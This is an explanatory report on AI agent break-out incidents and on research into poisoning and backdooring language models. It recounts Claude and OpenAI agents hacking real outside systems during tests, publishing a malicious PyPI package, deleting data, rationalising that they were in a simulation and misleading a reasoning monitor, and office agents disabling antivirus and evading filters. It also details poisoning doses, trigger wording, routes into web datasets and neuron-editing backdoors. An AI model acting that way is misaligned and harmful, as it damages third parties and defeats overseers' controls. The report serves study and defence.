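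OpenAI later gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. An agent planning to poison a public model would probably have mentioned it there, since the agents wrote openly about other things, including deception. The investigators found that the agents were preoccupied with the scorer, and poisoning somebody else's model would not have raised their scores.

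Wijk and colleagues think the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. They spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and one failed to say clearly that the disguised code change was malicious. The investigators' brief also didn't include determining how far the intruders had got into Hugging Face. Their findings are much stronger on what the intruders were trying to do than on whether every file on the site was untouched.

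The agents therefore very likely did not poison public models deliberately or on a large scale. The evidence is weaker on whether they made a small change through one of the stolen accounts.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered real outside systems. It later discovered that the search had missed some records, one of which contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

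The four cases had the same cause. An outside company had built hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. Each worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

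Claude Mythos 5 did the most to reach other people's computers. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most software written in Python. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a number, it tried to use online payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database.

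In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model entered several outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to end its task.

Of these incidents, the PyPI package is the most relevant to poisoning. Mythos 5 put a harmful package into a public supply chain and strangers' machines ran it, which is further than the OpenAI agents got with their swapped image. But Mythos 5 published a new package under its own account rather than altering one that people already trusted. The package also did its damage as soon as a computer ran it, whereas poisoned data does its damage after a delay.

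On July 30, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be their actual belief. If so, whoever had left the internet connection open was mainly at fault.

Anthropic changed its view after further experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, after editing the evidence to make the surroundings look more real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking at about the same rate, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. In the original run, Mythos 5 had several times responded to signs that a system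 was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue, and called this biased reasoning. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because the model usually carried on attacking when Anthropic reran that case.

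Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario to see how often the behaviour would recur. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but still a high rate for such harmful actions. The newer models took them only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the rates may overstate what the models would do on the real internet. The rates might also understate it, if a model can convince itself that it is in a simulation when it is not, as Mythos 5 did.

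### Agents doing ordinary office work

All the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into outside systems in these incidents were taking hacking tests, so the break-ins may not show that an agent told to write a report would also hack something. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a relevant experiment. Irregular sells this kind of security testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding that agents are dangerous.

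Irregular built a simulated company network and gave agents three office jobs. In one, a lead agent told another to fetch information from the company's internal wiki. The wiki denied the second agent access to a document, but the lead agent would not accept this as a reason to stop. The second agent then read the wiki's source code, found a secret key there and used it to pose as an administrator. In another job, an agent had to download a file that turned out to be malware. The computer's protection software blocked the file, so the agent found an administrator's password in a local file and switched the protection off.

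The last job is weaker evidence of unordered behaviour, because a malicious user asked the two agents to include passwords in social media posts. The agents were writing the posts from technical documents that contained the passwords. One agent objected, but the other persuaded it by claiming that management had approved the post. When a filter blocked the text, the agents chose how to evade it, and hid a password in the post in a form the filter did not recognise.

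None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned hacking, but some contained encouragement of a kind developers often use, such as telling the agent that a task was urgent or that it should find a way past errors. Irregular thinks this encouragement, broad access to tools and pressure from other agents all helped to cause the behaviour. It reports offensive actions in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which is too vague to compare with Anthropic's rates. Irregular had placed a key or password within reach in at least two of the jobs, so the experiment can't show how often an office agent would find one in a real company.

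The experiment shows that an obstacle and an instruction to keep going were sometimes enough to lead an agent to hack, even though nobody had told it to. But the agents were trying to access a document or a file, and Irregular does not report that any of them altered training data.

### Failed containment or misbehaving agents

These incidents can be read as failures of containment. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI's agents were also working without the protections that its customers' agents have. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments with ExploitGym tasks. Its models attacked outside infrastructure more than 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged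 most of the dangerous ones in the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI checked.

On this reading, the incidents are weak evidence about the agents that most people use, because few customers will ever combine disabled safeguards, hacking tasks and very long running times as the tests did. OpenAI's tests also included many tasks that nobody could solve.

But the containment failed in different ways at the two companies. Anthropic's partner had left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI had closed the direct route to the internet, but its agents escaped through unknown flaws in the package store, and did so again after OpenAI repaired it. A barrier that works only if agents don't find another flaw will become less reliable as they get better at hacking. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar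 incidents.

Many of the OpenAI agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and did it anyway. Mythos 5 disregarded strong evidence that it was harming real systems. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled the monitor into judging that nothing harmful had happened. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, did catch the behaviour.

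The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody can work out from this count how often such incidents happen, because the number of uneventful runs is unknown. But with so many cases, it is hard to treat the summer's break-ins as a single freak event.

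Both readings are correct about what would have prevented the incidents. Either a sealed sandbox or agents that gave up when only harmful options remained would have been enough. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were reckless in pursuing a task, and the investigators found no plan to influence future models.

Even well-engineered containment, however, can't fully prevent data poisoning. A company can keep an agent that is taking a hacking test away from the internet and other people's files, but an agent whose job is to clean a dataset or publish a model needs write access. Its developer can restrict which files it may change and have someone review the changes, but some of the protection has to come from how the agent behaves.

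## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor, and how much is needed

Experiments show that a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. In the best-known study, 250 documents made models produce gibberish whenever the input contained a trigger phrase. Planting a backdoor that reliably made an agent run an attacker's commands took about half a million pretraining documents. Attackers who can tamper with the much smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning may need only a hundred examples.

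### Why clean data does not cancel the poison

Each step of training moves a model's weights slightly in the direction that would have made its error smaller. Imagine a very simple model in which one weight, *w*, controls how strongly the trigger leads to the planted behaviour. After each example, that weight changes by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,e\,x$$

Here *e* is the error, η is a small number that sets the step size, and *x* is 1 if the example contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so *x* is 0 and the weight does not change. The poisoned examples all move it in the same direction. The weight also does not affect how the model handles text without the trigger, so the model's ordinary behaviour stays the same.

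A language model is more complicated than this because each weight takes part in many tasks, so clean training can disturb the planted link by accident. But the clean data has no examples of the trigger followed by normal behaviour, so it doesn't consistently weaken the link.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a slightly richer case, in which a single artificial neuron learns to sort data into two classes after an attacker has added a trigger to some examples and given them the wrong label. When the share of poison is small, the loss of accuracy on clean data is proportional to the square of that share, so halving the poison cuts the loss to about a quarter. An attacker can make up for using less poison with a stronger trigger, such as a more visible mark on an image. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten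 times as strong if the neuron can't learn new features, but only about three times as strong if it can. Modern networks do learn their own features, and attackers had the same advantage against small image classifiers.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then labelled other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8 per cent of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Without the clean images, the classifier could learn to predict the wrong labels from the shapes of the digits. Once those images were added, it could predict the wrong labels only from the patch.

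The same thing happened in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for no named user, the second copy answered 72 per cent of Michael's questions in German. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, so the varied text in a web-scale dataset would probably help an attacker much less.

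### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

The researchers tested it by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that amount, the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens and the smallest on about 12 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training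 set and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and a long run of random tokens. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure it, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable according to the model. If the model gave the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

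$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A text has a perplexity of 50 if each of its tokens had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work at any size. With 500, the backdoor appeared at nearly the same point in training for all four sizes. Doubling or halving the clean data made little difference, because the backdoor appeared once a model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents.

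The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest models' standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest models'. The attack still worked on the largest models, even though their share of poison was more than twenty times smaller. This may be because, as in the simple model above, clean examples do not move the trigger's weight, however many there are. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

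The researchers found the same pattern with two other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

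The researchers write in their summary that 250 documents can plant a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". In Fortune, Nolan (2025) reported that a very small number of malicious files can teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways". The study does not show the popular version of the finding, that anyone can permanently corrupt any model with 250 web pages.

The researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so they did not test whether an outsider could get it there. Anthropic considers getting it there a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The study also does not support the word "permanently". The researchers did not put the pretrained models through the later training that turns them into assistants,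 and more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Nor does the study support "any model", because the largest model tested was small by the standards of leading AI companies.

The planted behaviour was also simple and fairly harmless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that it does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

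### Planting an action instead of gibberish

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published a much closer test of the feared attack. They wanted an agent to download and run a program from the attacker's website whenever it met the trigger. The attacker could change that program at any time, so one fixed learned behaviour would give the attacker lasting control over what happened on the victim's computer.

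Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1 per cent of this text was poison, or about half a million short documents. They then turned each model into an agent with three rounds of fine-tuning, all on clean data.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents demonstrated the attack with a conversation in which a user mentioned the trigger and an assistant responded with the malicious command. Others stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. One was written like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentioned in passing that a certain kind of file path requires the command. The declarations worked far better. With the company name "anthropic" in a file path as the trigger, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on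 92.7 per cent of prompts after training on declarations, compared with 3.2 per cent after training on demonstrations. The researchers suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but leaves a false belief uncorrected. The declarations are also harder to filter out, because they look like ordinary technical writing.

On a single try, the same agent ran the command 50.9 per cent of the time, which would still be disastrous in a product. A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger, succeeding 10.5 per cent of the time over 32 tries and 1.8 per cent on a single try. The poisoned models did ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

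The backdoor therefore survived a small but realistic version of the training that turns a model into an agent, and in some cases it became visible only during that training. With the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 0.4 per cent of prompts after pretraining and 13.1 per cent after the first round of fine-tuning, again counting the best of 32 tries. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format agents use to give commands, so it may have learned the rule without being able to act on it.

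Much smaller amounts of poison were far less effective. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three model sizes, and the finished agents never issued the command. The comparison with the earlier study is not quite fair, because these documents were only about 200 tokens long and 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text. But 2,500 documents, with slightly more text than the earlier study's 250, also had very little effect. Given 32 tries per prompt, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, and it did so on 0.07 per cent of single tries. These were single runs, and results from repeated runs at the full dose varied widely, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, planting this action clearly took far more poison than planting gibberish.

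It also isn't clear whether the success of this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. Success rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest agent to 92.7 per cent in the largest, but in the main experiments every model trained on the same amount of text, so those experiments can't separate the effect of number from that of share. If the number matters, half a million documents might be enough for a model trained on ten trillion tokens. If the share matters, the attacker would need a hundred times as many.

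Poisoning does not always persist better in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the same 0.1 per cent share of poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the attacker's favourite 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning cut that difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4. The attack used no trigger, which may partly explain the contrast. A general preference affects ordinary conversations, so later training can weaken it, but the same training may leave a rule about an unusual file path unchanged.

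### Poisoning the examples that teach an agent to act

Attackers who can reach fine-tuning data need much less poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned agents for two kinds of work, serving a shop's customers with software tools and carrying out tasks on websites. They planted a backdoor that made the agents send private information about the user or the task to an outside server.

In the first experiment, the attacker supplied some of the training examples directly. The customer-service agent learned from about 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect, and adding 80 caused the leak in about 1 per cent of tasks, but adding 100 caused it in 97 per cent. The web agent, which learned from about 45,000 examples, needed at least 225 poisoned ones to show any effect. With 454, it leaked information in 99 per cent of tasks. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary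 tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data.

The wording of the trigger mattered a great deal. When 5 per cent of the web agent's data was poisoned, a trigger that read like a normal description of a web page worked 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for a similarly long string of random identifiers. Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A natural-looking trigger may therefore be both easier for a model to learn and harder for a person to notice.

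Boisvert and colleagues then tested environment poisoning, which works through a teacher agent. In the customer-service case, the teacher followed hidden instructions returned by a tool that appeared to keep compliance records, and 200 of its 4,000 recorded examples contained the leak. An agent trained on these recordings leaked information in every test. In the web case, two other models checked the recordings for quality, but 1,242 poisoned examples still reached the training data, and the agent trained on it leaked information in about 92 per cent of tests.

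In this experiment, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so the attack could be mistaken for ordinary prompt injection. To check, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same instruction to agents that had not been trained on poisoned data. It worked on them 17 per cent of the time in customer service and 41 per cent on the web. Poisoning made the agents much more likely to follow the attacker's instruction, but the attacker would still have to get the instruction to the trained agent.

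The safeguards mostly failed. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, over the training data, and none caught more than 8 per cent of the directly poisoned examples. The one that caught the most also flagged about half of the harmless customer-service examples, because they contained addresses and card numbers. Two guardrails that monitored the finished agents at work made little difference. Another method checked for unusual activity linked to the changes fine-tuning had made to a model's weights. It flagged every attack but also at least 97 per cent of harmless tasks, so its warnings would be useless in practice.

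The only partial success was a guardrail called AprielGuard, which caught 69.3 per cent of the web examples that contained hidden instructions and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. It would have missed more than 370 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is more than enough for the attack, since 225 had some effect in their first experiment. But they got their near-perfect result with 454, so the filter might have weakened the attack considerably. They did not test this by retraining the agent on the filtered data.

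Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor either. One customer-service agent got better at its job by practising on clean tasks, but still leaked information in over 99 per cent of tests with the trigger. The training rewarded the agent only for completing the task, which it could do while leaking information.

Other experiments confirm that the amount of poison needed depends on the behaviour. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the prompt as the trigger and reached an average success rate of 91 per cent with 90 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) planted a more complicated behaviour. Once the computer's date reached a chosen year, the agent did what the user asked but also uploaded the user's passwords and keys, without mentioning the upload in its reply. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750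 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that too much poisoned data can make a backdoor easier to catch. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents began uploading passwords before the chosen year. This fits Clarke and colleagues' finding that a model needs clean examples to learn that the behavior depends on the trigger.

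### How outsiders get text into a training set

In all these pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get it past the people and programs that collect the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this.

The first is to buy domains listed in a dataset of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets of images and found that many of the listed domains had expired. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02 per cent of the images in each of the ten datasets.

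The second exploits the predictable schedule of the Wikipedia copies that developers train on. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if an attacker edits a page just before the copying program reaches it, the edit can end up in the copy, where it stays after editors repair the live page.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the ten datasets then added digital fingerprints, so that anyone who downloads an image can check whether it has changed. But an image also fails the check after a harmless change, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying pages in a random order or delaying new edits until trusted editors have had time to reject them. The attacks relied on weaknesses in particular datasets as they stood in 2023, and the fixes have made the same attacks harder.

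Public comments offer a broader route. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in a training set. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced these with poisoned text and ran the pages through the tools that the developers of one open model use to prepare their data. The poison survived the conversion of the page to plain text 71.9 per cent of the time. Three filters then looked for badly formed pages, text in other languages and poor writing, and together let through 5.5 per cent of the rest. For a page chosen at random, the chance of success is therefore

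$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Graf and colleagues think that automated commenting could manage this.

That figure may be too high, because it includes pages without comments. An attacker who posted only where comments were open would need a little over 6,000 comments, if the other estimates held and nobody deleted them. But the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain only a small fraction of the poisoned text used in the 250-document study. Getting Hu and colleagues' half a million documents through the same filters would take more than 12 million comments.

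Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, and other developers may filter their data differently. Some have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept the meaning of about two-thirds of the biased claims about companies. Online adverts were not a workable way to plant poison, because the text that web crawlers save usually does not include them.

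An agent with write access to a finished dataset could avoid most of these obstacles, because the data would already have been collected and filtered. But a developer who downloaded the dataset might filter it again.

### Whether people have already tried it

When Carlini and colleagues published their paper in 2023, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They also looked for signs that anyone was using the expired-domain method against the datasets they studied, and concluded that nobody was. They thought one possible reason for the lack of attacks was that earlier research had not explained how an attacker could get poison into such a dataset. Their paper did explain how, so their finding is weak evidence about the years since.

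People have long used similar methods for other purposes. Criminals buy expired domains to spread malware or take over email addresses at those domains. Spammers and propagandists post comments in bulk and run networks of fake accounts. They have mostly targeted human readers, but a web crawler may also collect what they write. If a model later repeated one of their false claims, it would be hard to tell whether someone had meant to poison it.

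## How a published model's weights can be altered

Anyone can download an open-weight model and plant a backdoor in the copy. One researcher did it in about an hour for less than $100, and a Microsoft team did it by changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. But a tampered copy harms nobody else until other people run it. To get them to run it, an attacker needs control of a trusted account, a new release that people want, or access to the systems where a developer stores its models.

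### Altering a copy and getting others to run it

An open-weight model is a set of files, and changing a downloaded copy does not affect the original or its users. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on a security blog, describes how users can protect themselves from a hostile version by checking its hash, a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so software set to accept only the original's hash will reject the hostile version.

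This works only for people who have chosen a clean version and stuck to it. Someone who asks for the latest version gets whatever is on the publisher's page at that moment. If an attacker changed the weights before the developer published them, the tampered file is the official one and its hash will match.

The most direct way to reach a model's existing users is to take over the account that publishes it. OpenAI's agents held credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and could have replaced a popular model's weights if any of those accounts belonged to its publisher. An attacker could also replace weights through a compromised development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. An employee with write access to the weights could alter them without breaking in.

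Models available only as an online service are vulnerable to this too. Customers never receive the weights, so they can't check the hash. flyingpenguin points out that the provider can also replace the model without telling them. An intruder who swapped the weights inside such a company could reach all of its customers at once.

An attacker can publish a new model without breaking into anything, but people need a reason to download it. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (ProjectDiscovery, 2026) suggests that the reason could be abliteration, which means finding the direction in a model's weights that is responsible for refusing requests and subtracting it. People routinely upload abliterated versions of popular models to Hugging Face, and ProjectDiscovery considers this the most common reason that users download modified weights without checking them. These users expect the weights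 to differ from the original, so a difference would not alarm them.

ProjectDiscovery, a security company, built a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model and ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model sent the project's credentials to an outsider. The company installed the model itself, so the demonstration shows only what can happen after someone is persuaded to use it. Claude Mythos 5's malicious PyPI package is better evidence that an account with no reputation can attract users, although people may be more careful about which language model they run.

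### Fine-tuning a copy on poisoned examples

The simplest way to alter a copy is to fine-tune it on a small set of poisoned examples. The attacker chooses every example and has no filters to get past.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, carried out the best-known recent experiment of this kind. Digital Trends, drawing on an article in The Register, reported in July 2026 that she began by fine-tuning an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when a user had told it not to. That proved easy, so she tried to plant a backdoor. After training on ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker execute commands on the computer running it. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

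Ten is far fewer than the 100 that Boisvert and colleagues needed for a reliable attack on a customer-service agent. Paxton-Fear may have mixed much less clean data with the poison, and the behaviour she planted was easier to teach. Language models already write insecure code by accident, so her examples only had to make an existing mistake more common, whereas Boisvert and colleagues had to teach an agent to send private information to a particular server.

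There are too few published details to settle this. Digital Trends does not name the models, say how many pieces of code Paxton-Fear checked, give a success rate or describe a trigger. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French article about the experiment, says the technique can plant behaviours that appear only under specific conditions. If the model wrote flawed code all the time, the experiment produced a bad coding model rather than a backdoor in the usual sense, and ordinary security tests would be much more likely to catch it.

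Digital Trends also reports that Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise, but gives no figures. In other experiments, Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked best in their largest model, but neither the 250-document study nor Graf and colleagues' experiment found the same pattern. Paxton-Fear's observation may well be right for the models she tried, but it does not establish a general rule.

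AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher at another security company planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, including two of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with one small round of fine-tuning for each. Every model the researcher checked behaved the same way. The five had different internal designs, so the weakness doesn't seem to be limited to one developer's product. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post about coding agents, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved sets of weights) can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

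Fine-tuning can change more than the attacker intends. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models fine-tuned on poisoned data with models fine-tuned on clean data. The two groups mostly scored about the same on three common tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the poisoned models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. But someone who downloads a tampered model has no clean version to compare it with, and would probably attribute an unusual score to ordinary fine-tuning.

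### Editing a few neurons directly

Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, but an attacker can also make large changes to a few. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a Microsoft technique that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons.

A neuron is a small unit inside the model that responds to certain patterns in the text so far and makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that Nvidia built for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons in the layer that Lazarus edits. Some are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's output in ordinary use. Lazarus changes these neurons so that each one promotes a single token of the attacker's command, and only when the trigger has appeared and the earlier part of the command is already in place. When the trigger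 appears, the neurons fire one after another and the model writes out the whole command.

The number of neurons limits the length of the command but not the damage it can do. A command of a few tokens can download and run a much longer program with all the permissions the user gave the agent. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a date, a customer's name or an error message. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a demonstration in which an edited agent was repairing a server and worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script.

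In the main tests, Zeng and colleagues used a harmless command that printed a short message. They edited seven neurons in Nemotron using 23 recorded examples, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model then predicted the full command in at least 98.8 per cent of the test sessions that contained the trigger. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. With six neurons edited, it predicted the command 51 per cent of the time when the edit used 23 examples and 83.7 per cent when it used about 2,400. The technique also worked on a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT.

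None of the models produced the command without the trigger. For Nemotron, the researchers checked more than 2,000 trigger-free sessions for each type of trigger. Zero failures in 2,000 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 per cent, so a widely used model might still occasionally produce the command without the trigger and expose the tampering.

Zeng and colleagues say that Lazarus works "without model training", but this needs a qualification. They can calculate the new weights directly, and the resulting backdoor usually fires when it should. The calculated edit can also disturb the model's ordinary output, which they measure with KL divergence. This is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. If the average divergence is *K*, the average share of probability that moves from some tokens to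 others is at most

$$\sqrt{K/2}$$

In one test on Nemotron, the calculated edit gave a *K* of 2.82, too large for the formula to set a useful limit. Zeng and colleagues then adjusted only the edited neurons with a few hundred small training steps. This cut *K* to 0.0022, which means that on average no more than about 3.3 per cent of the probability moved. For Nemotron and Qwen, the training steps had success rates between 77.8 and 97.9 per cent even without the calculated starting point. The most convincing version of Lazarus therefore uses training, but on such a small part of the model that it needs very little computing power.

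The edited models did about as well as the originals on standard tests. Zeng and colleagues made two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B, one for triggers in the user's request and one for triggers that appear during the task. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original solved 65.8 per cent of the problems on a single try, and the edited versions solved 65.4 and 65.8 per cent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and both edited versions completed 37. The models had one attempt at each task, so a difference of four could easily be chance, and a buyer would be unlikely to notice it even if it were real.

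Getting an agent to carry out the command is harder than getting a model to write it. An agent's software runs a command only if the model writes it in a format the software accepts, and formats differ between programs. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit on examples in 15 formats and tested it with three agent programs. It produced the complete action 75 per cent of the time in one program and 26 per cent in another, although the training examples included both formats. In the third program, whose format was not in the training examples, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. An attacker who publishes a model won't know which software its users will choose, and would have to accept failures like these.

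The success rates also come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model would predict the command at the right point. Zeng and colleagues say that testing triggered models that act freely would help show whether the results hold for complete attacks. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, said that the research justified preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*. His criticism is fair about the wider attack, but there is strong evidence that a handful of neurons can hold a precise, well-hidden command. ITPro adds that Microsoft knew of similar results from researchers at Anthropic and MIT.

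### What the researchers asked Claude Code to do

The central idea of Lazarus is that someone can edit dormant neurons individually and chain them together to produce a longer output. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, discovered this autonomously in February 2026. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, Microsoft credits the agent more broadly, saying that it "discovered most of this threat autonomously".

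Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Claude to investigate whether a model could be backdoored without retraining it, TechRadar reports. His instruction set the goal and the main constraint, but apparently not the method. The agent identified the dormant neurons and refined the attack over several experiments. The paper describes the work as "a targeted use" of Claude Code, which fits this account better than the word "autonomously" alone.

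Researchers had been planting backdoors in image classifiers by editing weights since at least 2020, and had done the same to language models by 2024. Others had shown that many of a language model's neurons are inactive at any given moment. Opus 4.5 had probably learned about much of this work in training. Zeng and colleagues say that some earlier editing methods lose exact control of the planted text as it gets longer, a serious problem when the text is a command that must be correct to the last character. The agent solved that problem by giving each token its own neuron, which was a real advance.

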